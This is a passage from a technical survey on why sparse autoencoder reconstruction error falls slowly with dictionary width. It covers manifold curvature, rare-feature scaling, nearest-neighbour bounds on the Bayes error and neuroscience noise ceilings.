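In an appendix, Zaher and colleagues argue that the second-order error remains even with infinitely many latents, because *k* active latents span only a flat *k*-dimensional space and a curved manifold must depart from it. Their argument holds for any fixed set of latents over a neighbourhood of fixed size. However, as latents crowd together on the manifold, each set has to cover a smaller neighbourhood, and the second-order error shrinks with the square of the neighbourhood's size.

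The rate follows from a simple construction. Let the latents point at closely spaced points on a manifold with *d* intrinsic dimensions. An activation that lies among *d* + 1 neighbouring points is close to a weighted average of them, so *d* + 1 active latents can rebuild it with an error proportional to the curvature times the squared spacing. With *n* latents, the spacing is proportional to *n*^(−1/*d*). Squaring the error gives:

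squared error ≈ constant × curvature² × *n*^(−4/*d*)

The error goes to zero as the number of latents *n* grows, but slowly when the intrinsic dimension *d* is large. Halving the error takes about 13 times as many latents when *d* is 15, and about 90 times as many when *d* is 26.

The formula also explains the synthetic results without assuming a floor. Intrinsic dimension appears in the exponent, so it sets how fast error falls as width grows. Curvature appears only in the multiplier, so it raises the error at every width, including the largest one tested, but does not by itself imply a floor at infinite width. The formula describes a single smooth manifold with perfectly placed latents, whereas a real activation probably combines several manifolds that have to share the active latents.

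Zaher and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in their appendix. In the conclusion, they describe the "geometric wall" as an error that grows with curvature and shrinks only slowly with extra width, over the widths they could train.

### Rare features

The third explanation needs neither noise nor curvature. It applies Olah's picture of countless undiscovered rare features to the reconstruction error. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this idea into a model of how an SAE allocates its latents. Feature *i* occurs on a share *p*ᵢ of tokens. If the SAE gives it *n*ᵢ latents, the remaining loss when it occurs is *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ). The best SAE with *N* latents divides them among the features to minimise:

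total loss = *p*₁*L*₁(*n*₁) + *p*₂*L*₂(*n*₂) + *p*₃*L*₃(*n*₃) + …

This sum assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real SAEs.

In the simplest case, each feature is either present at a fixed strength or absent, and one latent captures it completely. The best SAE with *N* latents then learns the *N* most common features. If frequency falls with rank *i* as *i*^(−(1+α)), the features the SAE misses contribute an error proportional to *N*^(−α). The scaling curve is therefore also a power law, and it falls very slowly when α is small.

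Limited training data can turn this slow fall into a plateau, because an SAE cannot learn a feature that rarely occurs in that data. The table illustrates this, assuming that α = 0.1, all features are equally strong, and the most common feature occurs on every token. The last column also assumes that an SAE needs 10,000 occurrences to learn a feature and trains on 16 billion tokens, the number used for the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries.

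| Latents | Error with unlimited data | Error with 16 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 131,072 | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| 1.05 million | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| 16.8 million | 17.9% | 25.8% |
| 1.07 billion | 11.8% | 25.8% |

With unlimited data, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many latents. With 16 billion tokens, the SAE can learn only about 440,000 features, so adding latents beyond that number doesn't reduce the error. A curve fitted to the last column would show a floor, but ten times as much data would lower that floor to 20.9%.

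Nobody knows the real value of α. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by frequency and found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They take this to suggest that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula frequency falls with exponent 1 + α, so these slopes would make α negative, which is impossible for an endless list of equally strong features because their total variance would be infinite. The frequencies of latents may be a poor guide to those of features. More speculatively, they suggest α could instead match the exponents with which language models improve as they grow, which researchers have estimated at 0.07 and 0.34.

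### When common manifolds crowd out rare features

Curved and rare features interact, because latents that tile a common manifold are not available for rare features. Michaud and colleagues study the case in which every feature's loss falls as *n*ᵢ^(−β). The outcome depends on which exponent is smaller:

- **α < β.** Additional latents on a manifold quickly stop being useful. The number of features the SAE learns grows in proportion to its width, and the loss falls as *N*^(−α), as it does without manifolds.
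- **β < α.** Tiling common manifolds keeps paying off. The number of learned features grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as *N*^(−β).

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as wide learns only about five times as many features.

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE for data in which the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features and used almost all its other latents on the manifold.

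Setting β to 0.05 reproduces this result. The SAE should keep adding latents to the manifold until another one there would reduce the loss less than learning a new feature. After 97 million latents on the manifold, the next one reduces the loss by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, in units where the most common feature has a frequency of 1. The feature ranked three-millionth has about that frequency, so learning it would reduce the loss by the same amount. As the SAE grows from 1 million to 100 million latents, the remaining loss falls only from 19.5% to 15.3% of its starting value. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the one manifold, even though the SAE has also missed every feature beyond the three-millionth.

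Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of the feature manifolds. On artificial hollow spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05. When they let the distance from the centre vary, as it would if features vary in strength, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They consider this setup more realistic and call the result probably the strongest argument against crowding out. Their loss also includes the sparsity penalty, so even where tiling continues, the reconstruction error may not follow the same curve.

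They also looked for tiling in real SAEs. Latents that tile a manifold finely should have close neighbours, but at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B only 10 to 100 latents in some SAEs had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE they examined more closely, every such neighbour was dead. This rules out very fine tiling of simple shapes like circles, but the test is weak for higher-dimensional shapes. On a sphere in eight-dimensional space, it takes about 130,000 randomly placed latents before a typical one has a neighbour that close.

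### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations predict slow improvement with width, so a longer scaling curve alone would not distinguish them well. Changing something else is more informative. The table gives rough predictions for an SAE with 32 active latents out of about a million, using Fletcher and colleagues' counting bound for the noise and the power laws above for the other two.

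| Cause of the error | Effect of doubling width | Effect of doubling active latents | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in 3,584 dimensions | 1% lower | 20% lower | Nothing, as there is no structure to use |
| Curved manifold with 20 intrinsic dimensions | 13% lower | Gradual gains, with the second-order error gone at about 230 | A decoder with local subspaces |
| Rare features with α = 0.1 | 7% lower | Little change | More or better-targeted training data |

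Existing results count against noise as the whole explanation. Engels and colleagues' second SAE explained more of the nonlinear error than any dictionary of its size could explain in evenly spread noise. They also found that larger SAEs have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, which is harder to interpret. If a wider dictionary only added rare features, the error should fall sharply on the tokens that contain them and stay the same elsewhere. But if every token contains many rare features, these changes would average out across tokens.

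Training on a narrow subject makes some rare features common without adding latents. The lower error of O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs therefore fits the rare-feature explanation well, but does not prove it, because narrower text may also contain fewer manifolds and less varied dense signals. A stricter test would be to train SAEs of the same width on increasing amounts of general text. If more text stopped reducing the error at a given width well before the curve of error against width flattened, lack of data could not explain the flattening.

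Curved features need a different kind of decoder. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* groups latents into blocks and limits the number of active blocks, so one block can represent a whole multi-dimensional feature. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few local directions, like a set of tangent planes. The drawback is that the regions must cover combinations of concepts, whereas an SAE can represent the concepts separately and add them. This may be why, in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison at layer 19 of Llama, a mixture model of this kind explained only about 55% of the variance, while most of their SAEs explained around 85%.

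Blocks avoid that drawback, and they could be tested on manifolds that researchers have already found. At layer 19 of Llama, one could give an SAE a block for the plane of the weekday circle, keep the total number of active latents the same, and compare how the error changes on weekday prompts and on other text. If the error fell only on the weekday prompts, the SAE's treatment of the circle caused part of it. If the error hardly changed, what remains on those prompts must come from something other than the circle.

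## Nearest-neighbour bounds on the best possible predictor

Replacing the linear decoder can lower an SAE's error only if the code still contains the information that the linear decoder missed. Trying other decoders one at a time cannot show that the information is gone, because an untried decoder might recover it. Statisticians can bound the error of every predictor at once by comparing data points with nearly equal inputs, since no predictor can be right about two points whose inputs match but whose targets differ. Applied to a dictionary, this method could separate the error due to information lost from the code from the error due to the linear decoder. However, even a billion activations are too few for this method at the intrinsic dimensions estimated for language models.

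### Bayes error

Suppose a predictor must guess a label from an input, and the same input can occur with different labels. The best strategy is to guess the most likely label for each input. The Bayes error is how often this strategy fails:

Bayes error = average over inputs of (1 − probability of the most likely label)

If half the inputs have only one possible label and the other half have two possible labels with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the Bayes error is 10%.

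With two labels, the Bayes error is the probability of the less likely label, averaged over inputs. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate it this way in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, for example by asking many people to label the same image to estimate the probabilities. With exact probabilities for 10,000 inputs, the paper's bound puts the estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, however many dimensions the inputs have. But most datasets contain only one label per input, so the probabilities are unknown.

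For numerical targets and squared error, the best prediction is the mean target for each input. What remains is the variance around that mean:

residual variance = average of (target − mean target for that input)²

*A nearest neighbor estimate of the residual variance* (Devroye, Györfi and colleagues, 2018) explains that the error of any predictor other than the best one is the residual variance plus the average squared distance between its predictions and the best ones.

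### The Cover–Hart bound

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart found in 1967 that a very simple classifier reveals a lot about the best one. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest input in the sample. Suppose there are two labels, and the less likely one has probability *r* at some input. If the sample is large enough, the nearest neighbour is practically the same input, so its label is an independent draw with the same probabilities. The rule fails when the two draws differ, which has this probability:

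*r*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)*r* = 2*r*(1 − *r*)

Let *E* be the average of this quantity over all inputs and *R* the Bayes error, which is the average of *r*. Two facts then bracket *E*:

- Since *r* is at most one half, 2(1 − *r*) is at least 1, so *E* is at least *R*.
- The average of *r*² is at least *R*², so *E* is at most 2*R*(1 − *R*).

Solving the upper limit for *R* turns it into a lower bound on the Bayes error:

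(1 − √(1 − 2*E*)) ÷ 2 ≤ *R* ≤ *E*

If the nearest-neighbour error is 0.18, the Bayes error is between 0.10 and 0.18. It is 0.10 if every input has a 10% chance of the less likely label, and 0.18 if the two labels are equally likely for 36% of inputs and the label is certain for the rest. The nearest-neighbour error alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, give the version for *C* labels:

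*R* ≥ *E* ÷ (1 + √(1 − *C* × *E* ÷ (*C* − 1)))

For two labels, this reduces to the bound above. With 50,000 labels, roughly the vocabulary size of a small language model, an error of 0.18 gives a lower bound of 0.094.

These bounds hold for the error that the rule reaches with unlimited data. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* points out that they also need the label probabilities to vary smoothly with the input. With a small sample, the neighbours are further away and the rule usually makes more mistakes. If the rule has an error of 0.26 where unlimited data would give 0.18, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.15, which is too high because the true Bayes error could be 0.10.

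### Squared error

The regression version gives an exact value instead of a range. If two targets have the same input and are otherwise independent, each varies around the same mean, and their average squared difference is twice the variance. Therefore:

residual variance = ½ × average of ‖**y** − **y′**‖²

Here **y** and **y′** are two independent targets for the same input. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) proves this for target vectors of any finite length, which covers activations.

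Real data seldom contain the same input twice, so estimators use nearest neighbours. The simplest takes half the mean squared difference between neighbours' targets. Devroye and colleagues' 2018 estimator works with products instead:

1. Split the data into two halves of *n* points each.
2. For each point in one half, find its nearest neighbour in the other.
3. Multiply the two targets and average the products.
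4. Subtract the result from the average squared target.

The noise in the two targets is independent, so it averages out of their products. If the neighbours are close enough, the average product is the average square of the best prediction.

Devroye and colleagues prove that if targets lie between −*L* and *L*, the variance of the average product is at most 9*L*⁴/*n*, whatever the input dimension *d*. With a million pairs and *L* = 1, its standard deviation is at most 0.003. Even under favourable smoothness conditions, their bound on the estimator's bias shrinks only as *n*^(−2/*d*), and above four dimensions the bias can exceed the random variation. Estimates from different samples can therefore agree closely and still be far from the true value.

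The amount of noise may also depend on the input. For example, a code might lose very little on common words and a lot on rare ones. *Residual Variance Estimation in Machine Learning (2009)* analyses four estimators without assuming that the noise is the same for every input.

### From the code to the activation

For an SAE, the input is the code and the target is the activation. The any-decoder floor, *F*_any, is the residual variance divided by the variance of the activations. A better decoder could remove only the error above this floor.

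In the first worked example, for instance, the four-latent dictionary with two active latents gives the activations (3, 2, 1) and (3, 0.4, 2.2) the same code, with a strength of 3 on latent 1 and 2 on latent 2. The linear decoder outputs (3, 1.2, 1.6) for both, with a squared error of 1 each time.

Suppose (3, 2, 1) occurs three times as often as the other. Two random draws then differ 3/8 of the time, with a squared distance of 4 when they do, so the average squared distance is 1.5. Half of that, 0.75, is the lowest mean squared error any decoder can achieve on this code. A decoder achieves it by outputting the weighted mean, (3, 1.6, 1.3). Of the original squared error of 1, 0.75 therefore comes from information lost in the code and 0.25 comes from the decoder.

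If the floor for a real SAE were close to the total error, a new decoder could barely reduce that error, and the code would need more or different latents. A floor near zero would mean that the code still contains almost everything the reconstruction misses.

A geometric argument suggests that the floor could be very low. In a TopK or JumpReLU SAE, each active latent's strength is a linear measurement of the activation. By a theorem of Hassler Whitney, almost any 2*d* + 1 linear measurements are enough to distinguish all points on a smooth, bounded surface with *d* intrinsic dimensions. For *d* = 26, 53 measurements are enough, and the Gemma Scope SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied at layer 20 have about 60 active latents. If activations lay exactly on such a surface, and if the latents' directions worked as well as random ones, the code would determine the activation completely, even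 though the linear decoder leaves about 22% of the variance unexplained at a million latents. Noise-like components would break the argument, because they move activations off the surface. The decoder that recovers the activation could also be extremely complicated.

Gao et al., Engels et al. and Zaher et al. do not report this measurement, and possibly nobody has tried it on a feature dictionary. There is a close precedent in website fingerprinting, where an eavesdropper uses the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to guess which page someone is visiting. In *Bayes, not Naïve*, Cherubin (2017) used a nearest-neighbour method to put a lower bound on the error of any classifier that relies on a fixed set of features computed from the traffic. When the visitor could open only pages from a known list, the bound was about 6% without special defences and 69% with the strongest defence. As with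 a dictionary, the bound applies only to the chosen features, and better features could lower it.

Cherubin also explains why an older method greatly underestimated the error. It counted how many pages produced exactly the same traffic, but tiny differences in timing made nearly all traffic look unique. Codes have the same problem because their strengths are real numbers, so two different activations almost never have identical codes. Counting exact matches would therefore make the code appear to lose nothing.

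### From the code to the model's output

The target can also be the model's output, such as its probability for the next token. This would measure only the lost information that matters for the model's behaviour.

When the target is the model's output, however, the residual variance needs a baseline. Attention after a middle layer still brings in information from other tokens, so even the full activation at one position doesn't determine the output. One would have to estimate the residual variance twice, once with the activation as input and once with the code, and attribute only the difference to the code. At the final layer the baseline is zero, because the activation there determines the output.

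Devroye and colleagues designed a test of this kind for whether removing one component of the input makes the best prediction worse. They estimate the residual variance with and without the component on separate samples, and compare the difference with a threshold that shrinks as the samples grow. But the two estimates have different biases if the inputs have different dimensions. When the inputs are a code and an activation, the difference in bias could be as large as the effect under study.

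### Why the reverse test must give zero

The Bayes error of predicting the SAE's error vector from the activation **x** is exactly zero. The error vector is **x** − **x̂**, and the SAE computes **x̂** deterministically from **x**, so running the SAE and subtracting its output from **x** predicts the error perfectly. If a nearest-neighbour estimate replaced Engels and colleagues' linear map from the activation to the error, the part it failed to predict would therefore not be irreducible.

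The Bayes error on this task is zero, but a nearest-neighbour estimate would be above zero, and all of it would be bias. This is because neighbouring activations are not equal, and small differences between them can change which latents are active and make the error jump. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found cannot be a Bayes error, because a more flexible predictor could do better than their linear map.

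### How far away the neighbours are

The distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*), where *N* is the number of samples and *d* the intrinsic dimension, so halving the distance takes 2^*d* times as much data. For the 15 to 26 dimensions that Zaher and colleagues estimated, that is between about 33,000 and 67 million times.

Suppose, for example, that activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the code preserves them perfectly. The true residual variance is zero, so the estimate, half the mean squared distance between neighbours, is entirely bias. The table gives this bias as a share of the activations' variance.

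| Intrinsic dimensions | Bias with 1 million activations | Bias with 1 billion activations | Activations needed for a bias of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.02% | 78,000 |
| 15 | 11% | 4% | 35 trillion |
| 26 | 22% | 13% | 10²³ |

In 26 dimensions, a nearest-neighbour estimate from a million samples would put the irreducible share of the variance at 22% when the true share is zero. By coincidence, this roughly equals the total error of the widest Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20. The bias could be larger or smaller in practice, because real activations are not spread evenly and codes may have somewhat fewer intrinsic dimensions than the activations they describe. But more data will not remove it unless the codes have far fewer dimensions. Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries were trained on 16 billion activations.

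### No guaranteed rate

Better estimators might reduce the bias, but none can guarantee an accurate answer for every dataset. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) prove in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that no estimator of the Bayes error has a guaranteed rate of convergence without some condition on the data. This holds even when the inputs are whole numbers and there are only two labels.

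A thought experiment shows why. Imagine so many possible whole numbers that a sample almost never contains the same one twice. In one case, a coin flip has permanently fixed each number's label, so the Bayes error is zero. In the other, a new coin flip sets the label every time a number occurs, so the Bayes error is 50%. Without repeats, samples from the two cases can't be told apart. A larger sample would eventually contain repeats, but for any sample size, a large enough set of numbers makes them rare again. For squared error, Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) reach the similar conclusion that no estimate of the minimum error converges quickly for all distributions.

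Codes resemble these whole numbers. There are about 2³⁶² ways to choose 32 active latents out of 32,768. Even if only a tiny fraction of these combinations ever occur, they could far outnumber the activations in any dataset. So an estimator must compare codes with different active latents and assume that similar codes come from similar activations.

Assumptions of this kind can restore a guarantee. *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy (2013)* proves one for distributions that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast they can change with the input. For a dictionary, we would need to know how fast the average activation changes with the code, which is hard to learn from data when nearby codes are so rare.

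### How estimators perform in tests

Testing an estimator requires data with a known Bayes error. For real datasets, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, solved this by adding noise. They replaced each label, with probability ρ, by one chosen at random from all *C* labels. This raises the Bayes error from *R* to:

*R* + ρ(1 − 1/*C* − *R*)

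CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best listed classifier for it has an error of 0.5%, so the dataset's Bayes error is between 0 and 0.5%. Replacing half the labels at random must raise the Bayes error to between 45% and 45.25%, a range narrow enough to give a nearly exact answer for checking any estimator.

In a comparison of seven estimators of the best possible predictor's error on six image and text datasets, the one based on a single nearest neighbour did as well as or better than the others. It was also fast and insensitive to its settings. But none of the estimators worked well on raw pixels, and all of them needed features from a pretrained network, which bring images with similar content closer together.

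A similar check for dictionaries would add random noise of known variance to the activations and see whether the estimate rises by the same amount. A badly biased estimate would probably still pass, because the bias from distant neighbours would be present both before and after the noise was added. The check on CIFAR-10 is stricter because good classifiers already show that the starting value is close to zero.

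Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, used artificial two-class data so they could calculate the true Bayes error. They ran more than 2,500 simulations for each setting to find how many samples an estimator needs before 95% of its errors fall within a range of 5 percentage points. Across their four types of data, it needed 1,000 samples per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four.

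Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall, but no estimator met all of the requirements. The hardest of the four types of data had classes arranged on concentric spheres, which makes it the most similar to curved feature manifolds. With 12 features and 500 samples per class, the best estimator's errors spanned about 24 points. Using five times as many samples only narrowed this to 15 points. Wheat and colleagues also found that estimators can overestimate some values of the true Bayes error and underestimate others, in a pattern that depends on the type of data, so a single correction would not fix them.

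### The choice of distance

The nearest neighbour depends on the distance measure, and Euclidean distance between codes works badly. Suppose two latents of length 1 have almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. If one activation has strength 2 on the first latent and another has strength 2 on the second, their codes are 2.83 apart but their reconstructions are only 0.49 apart. Lowering the first activation's strength from 2 to 0.5 moves both its code and its reconstruction by 1.5. Distance between codes would therefore wrongly pick the weaker activation as the nearer neighbour, although the reconstruction from the second latent is closer.

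Measuring distance between reconstructions would fix this example, but it treats different codes as equal whenever they produce the same reconstruction, so the resulting estimate covers only decoders that work from the reconstruction. Renggli and colleagues handle a similar problem in classification by trying many transformations of the input and keeping the lowest estimate. This is safe with unlimited data, because transforming the input cannot add information.

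Gottschling and colleagues' bounds, published in October 2026, avoid assumptions about sampling but depend even more on distance. In their image experiments, they treat the labels of all images within a chosen distance of each image as alternative labels for it, which produces a new dataset with conflicting labels. They then use the average disagreement between labels to calculate a range that must contain the best possible accuracy on the new dataset. The calculation holds exactly for any finite sample and any type of model.

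For CIFAR-10, the best possible accuracy on the constructed test set is between 83.8% and 91.9%, while the best classifier that Renggli and colleagues list is 99.5% accurate on the original data. These results are compatible because they concern different datasets. The gap probably arises because the distance measure, which compares brightness patterns at several scales, places some images of different things close together. Gottschling and colleagues stress that their bounds depend on both the dataset and its distance measures, and that the computed value is only a proxy for the true Bayes error.

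They recommend basing the distance threshold on the amount of measurement noise. An SAE's codes contain no such noise, so by this rule the threshold should be zero. Almost every code would then have no neighbours, and the lower bound on the error would be close to zero. Any larger threshold would require a judgment about which codes count as equivalent.

### A test that works in one direction

Distant neighbours usually make the estimated floor too high, so a high estimate is weak evidence that the code has lost information. A low estimate would be good evidence that the code still contains most of what the linear decoder misses.

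Researchers could get this kind of evidence with fewer resources by training a large nonlinear network to predict activations from codes, then measuring its error on new data. Apart from sampling variation, the any-decoder floor cannot be higher than that error. If the network reached an FVU of 0.10 where the SAE has 0.22, a better decoder could lower the FVU by at least 0.12. If the network did no better than the SAE, the information might be missing from the codes, or the network might be too weak to extract it.

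A nearest-neighbour estimate would need a control to be worth adding. One option is to repeat it with the same codes but with the SAE's reconstruction as the target. The code determines the reconstruction exactly, so the true floor is zero and any higher value is bias. If the estimate were 17% for activations and 15% for reconstructions, the 17% would be weak evidence of lost information. Subtracting one from the other would not give the floor, because the parts of the activation that the SAE misses may change faster or slower with the code than the parts it captures.

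## Noise ceilings in neuroscience and their use on artificial networks

Nearest-neighbour estimates work poorly because two codes are almost never equal, and even the closest ones are far apart. Neuroscientists can more easily find out how much of a brain response a model could predict, because they can present the same stimulus many times and measure how much the responses differ. From this they calculate the noise ceiling, the largest share of the measured variance that any model of the stimulus could explain. A trained network responds identically every time, so its noise ceiling is 100%. Researchers can vary something else instead, such as the dictionary's random seed, but the result is not a limit on what dictionaries can explain.

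### Repeatable variance and noise

In a typical experiment, *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* (Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant, 2015) tested three models of how the brain responds to photographs of scenes. The researchers used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. To test the models, they showed each of four people 126 photographs 12 times. The same photograph does not produce the same response each time, because breathing, shifts in attention and the scanner itself all affect the measurement. A model may therefore score low because it is bad or because the data are noisy.

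To separate the two cases, the method treats each response as the sum of a signal, which depends only on the stimulus, and noise, which is independent from one presentation to the next. Let *S* be the variance of the signal across stimuli and *E* the variance of the noise. If researchers average the responses to *N* presentations, the signal stays the same and the noise variance falls to *E*/*N*, so the largest share of variance that a model can explain is:

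noise ceiling = *S* ÷ (*S* + *E*/*N*)

Suppose *S* is 0.4 and *E* is 0.6. For single presentations, the ceiling is 0.4 ÷ 1.0, or 0.40. After averaging ten presentations, it is 0.4 ÷ 0.46, or 0.87. The model's own score depends on the averaging too, so researchers divide the variance that the model explains by the signal variance:

fraction of explainable variance explained = (variance of **y** − variance of (**y** − **ŷ**)) ÷ *S*

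Here **y** is the list of measured responses and **ŷ** is the list of the model's predictions. A model that explains 30% of the variance in single-presentation responses explains 0.30 ÷ 0.4, or three quarters, of the explainable variance. With ten presentations, the same model explains 65% of the variance in the averaged responses, which is still three quarters of the explainable variance.

In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) used this score for neurons in mouse primary visual cortex. On 500 test images, each shown ten times, a neural network explained 73% of the explainable variance, compared with 31% for a simpler model with one linear filter and one nonlinear function. These averages cover only the 14,504 of 29,608 neurons that responded reliably. Researchers often exclude unreliable neurons because dividing by a signal variance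 near zero makes the score meaningless.

"Noise" in this method means any part of the response that doesn't repeat. Sahani and Linden (2003), in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, note that some of it may reflect meaningful changes in the animal's internal state. A model that also received data on whether the mouse was running could exceed the ceiling. The ceiling therefore applies only to models whose sole input is the stimulus, and the variance above it is the Bayes error of predicting the response from the stimulus. Repeated presentations work like nearest neighbours at a distance of zero, which removes the bias that makes the nearest-neighbour method unreliable for codes.

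### Estimating the ceiling

Nobody observes the signal directly, so its variance has to come from the repeats. Sahani and Linden derive a simple estimate from two measurable quantities, the variance of the averaged response and the average variance of a single response:

*S* ≈ (*N* × variance of the average − average variance of one response) ÷ (*N* − 1)

In the example above, this is (10 × 0.46 − 1.0) ÷ 9 = 0.4. The estimate is unbiased as long as the noise is independent between presentations, whatever its distribution. It can be negative when the true signal is weak.

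Hsu, Borst and Theunissen proposed a different route in 2004. They divide the presentations into two halves, average each half and calculate the correlation *r* between the two averages. Each half contains only *N*/2 presentations, so the correlation needs a correction:

noise ceiling = 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

With five presentations in each half of the example, *r* is 0.4 ÷ 0.52, or 0.77, and the formula gives 0.87 as before. This is a ceiling for the share of variance explained, and its square root, 0.93, is the ceiling for a correlation. Confusing the two makes a model look better or worse than it is. The estimate also depends on which presentations are in each half. Twenty presentations can be split into equal halves in 92,378 ways, so researchers usually average over a random selection of these splits.

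*Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) showed that splitting is unnecessary. The two approaches normalise by the same quantity, so Sahani and Linden's formula gives the ceiling directly. The scores still penalise different errors. If a model predicts the signal perfectly except that every fluctuation is twice as large as it should be, its fraction of explainable variance explained is zero, but its correlation with the responses, divided by the highest achievable correlation, is 1.

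The fraction also has no lower limit, so a few very bad predictions can dominate an average. For one set of 77 neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets, Schoppe and colleagues found a mean of 15%, which rose to over 19% when they replaced negative values with zero. They prefer the normalised correlation because it ignores errors of scale, which are easy to correct by rescaling a model's predictions. For an SAE, a correlation would hide shrinkage, which is an error of scale.

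Some simpler estimates skip the correction and are biased. The table shows their values for ten presentations in the example, where the true ceiling for a single presentation is 0.40.

| A single response compared with | Squared correlation |
|---|---|
| One other response | 0.16 |
| The average of the other nine (leave-one-out) | 0.34 |
| The true signal | 0.40 |
| The average of all ten, including itself | 0.46 |

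Comparing a response with other noisy responses underestimates the ceiling, which makes models look too good. Including the response in the average overestimates it, because the response then partly predicts itself. Studies of groups of people average over people instead of presentations. They get a lower bound by leaving the person being predicted out of the average and an upper bound by including that person. The range of 0.34 to 0.46 would then apply to ten people, and it narrows as more people take part. However, this design counts real differences between individuals as noise.

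In fMRI, the main difficulty is deciding how large the noise is. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, compared three ceilings for small volumes of brain tissue called voxels. One is the split-half method. Another, the Monte Carlo method, estimates the signal and noise variances, simulates clean and noisy responses, and takes the median correlation between them. The third is a formula of their own that calculates the same ceiling directly:

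highest correlation = √((variance of the responses − noise variance) ÷ variance of the responses)

The formula and the Monte Carlo method agreed in simulations, but the formula was over 800 times faster. For 50,000 voxels, it would take about 4 seconds instead of 50 minutes.

Researchers collect fMRI data in several runs, and the response to a stimulus can change between runs. If they estimate the noise without accounting for these changes, the noise variance is too low and both ceilings are too high. Calculating the variance from differences between runs corrects this and gives results similar to the split-half method. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues also point out that all these ceilings account only for noise in the test data, so a model of exactly the right form would still fall short if it had too little training data.

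### The limit of a class of models

Unlike a noise ceiling, which limits every model of the stimulus, a dictionary's floor limits only one class of models. Sahani and Linden estimated a limit like the dictionary's floor when they studied how well linear models could predict the responses of neurons in the auditory cortex of mice and rats if noise were not a problem. These models predict a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the sound's strength at each frequency over the preceding 300 milliseconds.

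Noise makes this hard to measure because it also distorts the fitted weights. A model's score on its training data is too high, since the weights partly fit the noise, and its score on new data is too low. For any one recording, the best linear model's score lies between the two, and the range widens as the noise grows. Sahani and Linden therefore plotted both scores against the noise level for 92 recordings and extrapolated them to zero noise. They concluded that linear models capture at most 40% of the repeatable variance.

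Sahani and Linden checked the procedure on simulated neurons that followed a linear model except that firing rates could not be negative. Both scores converged close to 100%. For the real neurons, a gap remained even at zero noise. They take this as a sign that linear models are too weak, because such a model can approximate the true response only near the stimuli it was fitted to.

The missing 60% resembles a dictionary's floor because it would remain even with perfect measurements. But the extrapolation is easier than for dictionaries, because zero noise is a finite distance from the cleanest recordings, whereas the constants in SAE scaling curves describe infinite width. Sahani and Linden do have to assume that the linear class works about equally well for all the neurons.

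Their way of bracketing the answer would not work well for SAEs. Linear regression finds the exact best weights for its training data, so its training score is guaranteed to be too optimistic on average. SAE training can end too early or settle on a poor dictionary, so even the training error can be higher than the best dictionary's error. And when an SAE is trained on billions of activations, using each about once, its errors on training data and new data are nearly the same. A small gap between them would show that the SAE had not overfitted, but not that it was close to the best possible.

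### Why a fixed network has no noise ceiling

Because a trained network is deterministic, the noise variance *E* is zero and the ceiling is 100%. Randomness enters only when software picks the next token from the model's probabilities, and it affects later activations only by changing the text they are computed from. The widest Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 20 leaves 21.9% of the variance unexplained, so it explains 78.1% of the total variance and, after normalising by the ceiling, the same share of the explainable variance.

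Even if a network were noisy, its noise ceiling would not apply to SAEs. A model of a neuron predicts the response from the stimulus, so it cannot predict the noise, but an SAE receives the response itself. In the example with a ceiling of 0.40, an autoencoder given single responses could in principle reconstruct them perfectly, including the 60% of their variance that is noise. An SAE's error comes from having to represent its input with a few latents.

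### Retrained networks and paraphrased inputs

One possible substitute for repeated presentations is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights and give every copy the same text. The copies' individual coordinates need not match, so one first has to align them, for example with a linear map from one network's activations to another's. The share of variance that the map predicts serves as the repeatable part and measures how far the training data and architecture determine what a network represents, at least in a form that a linear map can capture.

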